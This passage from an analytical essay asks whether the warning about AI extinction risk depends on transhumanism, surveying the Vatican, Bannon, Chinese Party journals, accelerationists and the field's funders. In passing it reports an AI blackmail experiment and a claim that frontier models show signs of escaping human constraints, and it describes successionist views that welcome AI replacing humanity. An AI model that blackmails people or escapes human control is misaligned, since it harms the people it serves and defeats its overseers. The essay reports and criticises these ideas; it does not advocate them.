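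Some campaigners now doubt that talk of extinction holds the public's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom belong to advocacy groups, say that such talk has failed to produce sustained public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. If they are right, people who want governments to act on extinction risk have a practical reason to talk about the present harms they are accused of obscuring.

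## Who warns, who wants to go faster and who pays

No survey has asked AI researchers whether they are transhumanists, so nobody knows how much more often transhumanists accept the warning about AI existential risk than other people do. The public statements and actions of prominent people are rougher evidence, but they can still provide counterexamples. Someone who consistently accepts the warning while rejecting transhumanism would show that the warning doesn't require it, and a transhumanist who doesn't give the warning would show that transhumanism isn't enough to produce it.

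The table sorts people by whether they accept transhumanism and whether they think AI could plausibly destroy humanity or permanently escape human control. Two of the names are new. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist, founded effective accelerationism, a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, hosts a political show that employs an editor to attack transhumanism.

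| | Accept the warning | Reject the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accept transhumanism | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Nick Bostrom | Guillaume Verdon, Hans Moravec |
| Reject transhumanism | Émile Torres, the Vatican, Steve Bannon | Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, Adam Becker |

If the critics were right about logical dependence, the bottom-left cell should be empty, or contain only people who are confused.

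### Opponents of transhumanism who accept the warning

Torres accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding their hopes for posthumans in a 2025 Truthdig article, but agrees with them that a superintelligence nobody could control would probably kill everyone. It might do so as a side effect, much as road builders destroy ant colonies. Torres doubts that anyone is close to building one, but is more pessimistic about step 2 than Yudkowsky and Soares, who think people could solve the alignment problem in principle. Torres sees no reason to believe this, and borrows Roman Yampolskiy's argument that keeping control of a system that constantly learns and rewrites its own code would take a "perpetual safety device", which is no more possible than a perpetual motion machine. Torres therefore wants a permanent ban on attempts to build superintelligence.

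The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because physicists reject perpetual motion based on well-tested laws, and nobody has found a similar law about software. But neither the comparison nor the ants involve posthumans or salvation. Torres used to be a longtermist and may have kept the belief from those years, but has since publicly attacked most of what longtermists believe and had a strong motive to attack this too.

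The Catholic Church opposes transhumanism as a matter of doctrine. *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note from two Vatican departments, objects that transhumanists treat the body as an obstacle, because the Church holds that a person is an inseparable unity of body and soul. The note also denies that a machine could have a mind like ours, and says that even an AI that seemed truly intelligent would remain "functional in nature". Step 1 requires only this functional kind of intelligence.

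The note's passage on existential risk has a narrower subject than the five steps and appears under the heading of warfare. The Vatican argues that machines that kill precisely on their own are a small step from machines that destroy on a large scale. Some AI researchers fear that such machines could threaten the survival of whole regions "or even of humanity itself". The Vatican thinks this danger deserves serious attention, but considers the possible misuse of AI by malicious people more urgent.

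Pope Leo XIV, elected a few months later, has spoken about several dangers, most of them different from the one in the five steps. *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a speech he gave to Catholic legislators in August about economic colonialism and the family. In October he urged governments to move towards banning weapons that choose their own targets, according to *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026).

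Pope Leo came closest to the warning on 28 September, on a flight home from France. When a reporter asked what the United States and China should do about catastrophic risks from AI, he replied that experts' concerns were not "fake news". In The Straits Times' *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'* (2026), he asks for research to ensure that AI never reaches the point where it "could destroy humanity". Winfield's *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not ‘fake news’* quotes him as saying "I sleep at night", but his first encyclical, launched in May, had already called for AI development to slow down.

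The pope said he was warning about AI because specialists are worried, and he didn't cite scripture. This is good evidence that the warning doesn't logically depend on religious premises, but poor evidence that it is true, because he relies on the experts whose judgement the critics distrust. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, even helped him launch the encyclical.

Bannon has opposed transhumanism for years. In 2023 he wrote the foreword to *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*, by Joe Allen, his show's transhumanism editor. In October 2025 he signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, along with more than 71,000 other people. They want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Bannon's dislike of transhumanism is one of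 his reasons for opposing superintelligence, which is the reverse of the connection the critics describe.

The other signatories have little in common. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon join forces against superintelligence development* lists the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the former UN human rights chief Mary Robinson and Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the Pope on AI. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, adds Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. But a signature is weak evidence of what someone believes about extinction, because the statement's preamble also mentions lost jobs, lost liberties and national security, and a signatory might care about only one of those. The signatories also don't oppose AI in general. In the Future of Life Institute's press release, *Prominent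 scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the organisers look forward to a "pro-human AI renaissance" built on ordinary AI tools.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed too. They are missing from the table because their stated reasons for worrying don't show what they think of transhumanism. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. He had thought AI was 30 to 50 years or more from becoming smarter than people, but no longer believed that. His main argument is that thousands of copies of a model can each study something different and pool what they learn almost at once, while people have to pass on knowledge slowly, by talking. He has also argued for step 3, that an AI will find it useful to gain more control whatever its goal.

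Bengio had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but he changed his mind in the months after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. He has written about fearing for his children and grandchild. Both men came to accept the warning after watching AI systems improve, evidence that Yudkowsky could not have had in the 1990s.

### A warning from Beijing

China is a better test than Geraci's Japanese robots of whether the warning depends on Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the world. Its ruling party is officially atheist. In November 2026 the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published Qing Yuan's (青原, 2026) *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the problems of governing AI internationally. Qing Yuan gives most of the warning in one sentence, writing that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals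 people didn't expect, and that the result might threaten human survival. Eleven days later the journal's website, 求是网, repeated the sentence in an extract, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

*Trump on superintelligence* (Jacquesthibs, 2026) cites the China specialist Matt Sheehan, who calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. Several things limit its significance. It may be the journal's own opinion and not a change of policy, and some Chinese readers take the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence. Qing Yuan doesn't ask anyone to slow down. The sentence follows longer passages on deepfakes, attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Much of the rest of the piece is about unnamed countries that restrict exports and exclude the developing world, and about a new AI organisation that China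 has set up in Shanghai. Warning of a danger that no country can handle alone could help China persuade others to join that organisation.

The idea may also have come partly from abroad. Good's term "intelligence explosion" is from Britain, and The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic researchers' talk of extinction had attracted attention in China. But Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the same risks. However the warning reached them, readers did not need a Christian upbringing to find it credible.

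Other Party theorists are unimpressed by it. Five months earlier, Yang Jianlei (杨, 2026), in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, described AI as a new tool of production in Marx's sense, with no consciousness or values of its own. Yang regards both the panic about machines replacing people and the blind worship of algorithms as confusions that need clearing up. Yang would fit best in the bottom-right cell, beside Ganascia, although the essay never names transhumanism. So two writers in Party theory journals can share a Marxist framework and still disagree about whether to fear AI.

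### The accelerationists

Transhumanists who reject the warning are easy to find. Torres's late 2023 Truthdig article, *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, is a hostile but detailed guide to Verdon's ideas. Verdon starts from the second law of thermodynamics, by which disorder in the universe increases. He adds the physicist Jeremy England's speculative theory that life arose because living things speed up this increase by using energy. Intelligent creatures use energy faster, companies and markets faster still, and a civilisation spread across galaxies would use it fastest. Verdon concludes that people should follow the "will of the universe" and build ever more powerful technology, above all AI. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at "zero or near zero".

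Torres doubts that Verdon has understood England's work, and points out that Verdon moves from what the universe does to what people ought to do. The universe's tendency towards disorder gives people no duty to add to it, just as gravity gives them no duty to jump off cliffs. Verdon calls merging people with machines "the transhumanist path forward", and he and a colleague say they have no particular allegiance to biological life. His argument relies on a cosmic purpose much more openly than any of the five steps does, and it leads him to dismiss the danger.

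The investor Marc Andreessen made a more worldly case in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023. He lists "existential risk" among the ideas he regards as enemies. He also writes that slowing AI down will lead to deaths, and that a death AI could have prevented "is a form of murder". Bostrom's later calculation about risky surgery relies on the same idea. Even if advanced AI would prevent all of the roughly 62 million deaths that occur each year, a year's delay would lead to the deaths of about 0.8 percent of the eight billion people alive. If a year of safety research lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points, the delay would still save lives on balance. So the charge of murder holds only if the risk is small or waiting won't reduce it, and both points are in dispute.

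Some people go further and welcome AI replacing humanity, a view called successionism. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for succession to AI instead of resisting it. Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (2025) is a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book by a veteran of the Extropians' mailing list. The reviewer calls handing the future to new intelligent beings "our cosmic destiny and duty". The reviewer accepts step 2, arguing that nobody could impose values on a mind much smarter than their own, but expects such a mind to have a wider range of values than people do, with room for compassion.

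That is close to what Yudkowsky believed when he was racing to build a superintelligence, as the reviewer acknowledges, admitting to a preference for "the original Yudkowsky". The reviewer thinks an AI could devour the Earth, but compares this to the risk of being killed by a random shooter tomorrow, which the reviewer considers no reason to stay at home. The comparison works only if the two risks are similar in size. On an average day, about one American in six million is murdered, and few of those by strangers. Someone who put the risk from AI that low could reasonably go ahead, but assuming that a mind nobody has met will be compassionate is a weak basis for such confidence.

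### Each side calls the other a religion

In a June 2023 essay, Andreessen compared people who fear AI to the apocalyptic cults of the past, and the Mindplex reviewer thinks Yudkowsky has gathered something like a "personality cult". People who accept the warning use similar language about the other side. Torres describes Verdon's vision as eschatological, or concerned with the last things. The Vatican says that anyone who treats AI as a substitute for God is committing idolatry. Andreessen gave this accusation some support by ending his manifesto with a list of the movement's "patron saints".

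Peter Thiel has made the most literal use of religion. In September and October 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the tyrant whom some Christians expect before the end of the world. The Washington Post, which obtained recordings, reported that he said the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, and that he named Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky as the kind of person he meant. Thiel was once among the largest donors to Yudkowsky's institute.

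Thiel worries that people who are frightened enough of a catastrophe will accept a world government with the power to prevent it. A sensible objection remains without the Antichrist, because whoever enforced a worldwide ban on superintelligence might need alarming powers, such as the right to inspect every data centre. An atheist can weigh this drawback against the benefits in step 5 as easily as Thiel can, but it doesn't make an uncontrolled AI any less dangerous. Thiel fears the people who warn about AI, while Leo XIV, also a Christian who has thought about AI and the end of humanity, tells everyone to listen to them.

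Most fights over AI laws have been about more ordinary matters. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Andreessen's investment firm favoured a single national policy, and Bannon campaigned against the ban. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1. The vote shows that accelerationists face opponents far outside Silicon Valley, but it shows little about whether senators fear extinction, because many of the state laws at stake concerned deepfakes or children's safety.

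The next month, Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose what they considered excessive regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group supporting candidates who want AI safeguards. By then much of the money on both sides came from companies building AI, as one would expect if the dispute were within one community.

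### Is it a family quarrel?

Torres thinks so, and calls the disagreement a "family dispute". On an imaginary map of ideologies five feet wide, Torres would put accelerationists and longtermists about an inch apart, with researchers who study AI's present harms three feet away. The resemblance is considerable. Both groups want civilisation to grow and spread through space, and neither insists that its members stay biological. Verdon thinks "stagnation is far more dangerous than growth", and the longtermist philosopher William MacAskill also fears stagnation. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days in 2023, has described himself as a doomer who is "basically e/acc on literally everything" except building human-level AI. ("E/acc" is short for effective accelerationism.)

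But Shear's one exception is the warning itself. A worldview that both groups share can't explain why only one of them gives it. The obvious explanation is that they disagree about steps 2 to 4. The physicists Edward Teller and Robert Oppenheimer worked on the atomic bomb in the same laboratory and later disagreed over whether to build the hydrogen bomb, which Oppenheimer opposed. Their common training can't explain that disagreement, though it does explain why both thought nuclear weapons were possible.

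Torres could reply that the shared worldview is still a necessary ingredient, because perhaps only people with an exaggerated idea of AI's power would worry about steps 2 to 4 at all. That is somewhat plausible for early writers, since hardly anyone outside the movement was discussing superintelligence in 2000. It is harder to maintain about people who began worrying after ChatGPT, or about Torres, who thinks a real superintelligence would be lethal. Almost any two positions also look similar if they are compared broadly enough. Yudkowsky and Verdon may want similar things for the world a million years from now, but this year Yudkowsky and Torres want governments to shut the research down, while Verdon wants governments to keep out of it.

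The few names in each cell of the table show that the combination exists, but they can't show how strongly transhumanism and acceptance of the warning go together. The table would look the same if nine out of ten people who accept the warning were transhumanists. If that many were, a critic could fairly ask whether they accept it partly because of their transhumanism, and it would also matter who had funded efforts to persuade them.

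### Who pays for the warning

For most of its history the field has depended on a few large donors with similar views. Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had put about $336 million into AI safety by mid-2023, by Stephen McAleese's count on LessWrong. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute coins worth about $665 million. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded that institute, is another major donor. Even Bengio's nonprofit LawZero began in 2025 with some $30 million from a group that included Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute.

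The field depends less on these donors now than it did in 2015, when very little of it would have survived their withdrawal. The British government put £100 million into the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, which ran the most revealing tests of 2026. Companies also pay for a good deal of safety research. Chin and colleagues found that Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI and the South Korean firm NAVER all cover loss of control in their safety policies. But new money doesn't necessarily bring new people, and many of the researchers at the institute and these companies learned about the subject from the community the donors built.

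Money from AI companies raises a different suspicion, since they gain from talk about how powerful their products are. Investors take a machine's power to end the world as a sign that it can also make a profit. Large firms can afford to comply with strict rules that would put a small competitor out of business. Developers can even treat the warning as a reason to build dangerous AI, if they think someone less careful will otherwise build it first. Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 rested on similar reasoning.

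In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) coded, sentence by sentence, 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025, and found that they often mention a risk only to introduce more technology as the solution. That supports the critics' suspicion. But the executives differed widely, and after ChatGPT appeared their writing became more polarised and generally more enthusiastic about technology. If fear were their best sales pitch, they might have been expected to use more of it as investment grew. The sample is too small to settle the matter.

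Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, sells the chips that nearly all of these companies depend on, and he says that safety concerns about AI are overblown. He has as much to gain as anyone from a belief in AI's power, so commercial interest doesn't reliably lead executives to predict disaster. It probably leads them to say whatever suits their own company, which may be a reason to ignore executives on both sides and look at what people lose by warning.

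In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. Smith (2026) reproduces his public messages in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. Coxon accused both companies of gambling with people's lives and said their staff's fears are "not a marketing stunt". By his account, executives express these fears in private but tone them down in public. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the blackmail experiment and still works at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent. He added that the company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

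Someone who gives up a job at Anthropic to say this is very probably sincere, and no marketing department would have asked Hubinger to say that there is no plan. But sincere people can be wrong. A company can also profit from its employees' honest beliefs, and it may have hired them partly because of those beliefs.

Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors have roughly this worry. Their study of the field's culture appeared in *First Monday* in 2024, in the same issue as the TESCREAL paper. They concluded that AI safety is founded on ideas from effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk, and that overlapping groups interested in these ideas have merged into one community. They looked at four of its activities, which support one another: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. For example, a student who reads the forums may be advised to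 work on AI safety and then get a grant to do research. Forecasters cite that research when they estimate the risk, and their estimates bring in more students and donors. Ahmed and her co-authors think that moral convictions and claims to knowledge have fused in this culture, and that outsiders need to understand the culture before they can judge the claims.

Most academic fields recruit and reward their own in a similar way, but a chemist who is wrong will usually find out from an experiment, while a mistaken forecast about superintelligence may go uncorrected for decades. Carlsmith's estimate of feasibility, for example, drew partly on investigations at Open Philanthropy, his employer. If those investigations reached overconfident conclusions, a reader looking for a second opinion in 2021 would have found that many of the available ones came from work the same funder had paid for. Open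 Philanthropy did later fund the eight-week debate between sceptics and worried participants, which was a good way to look for mistakes.
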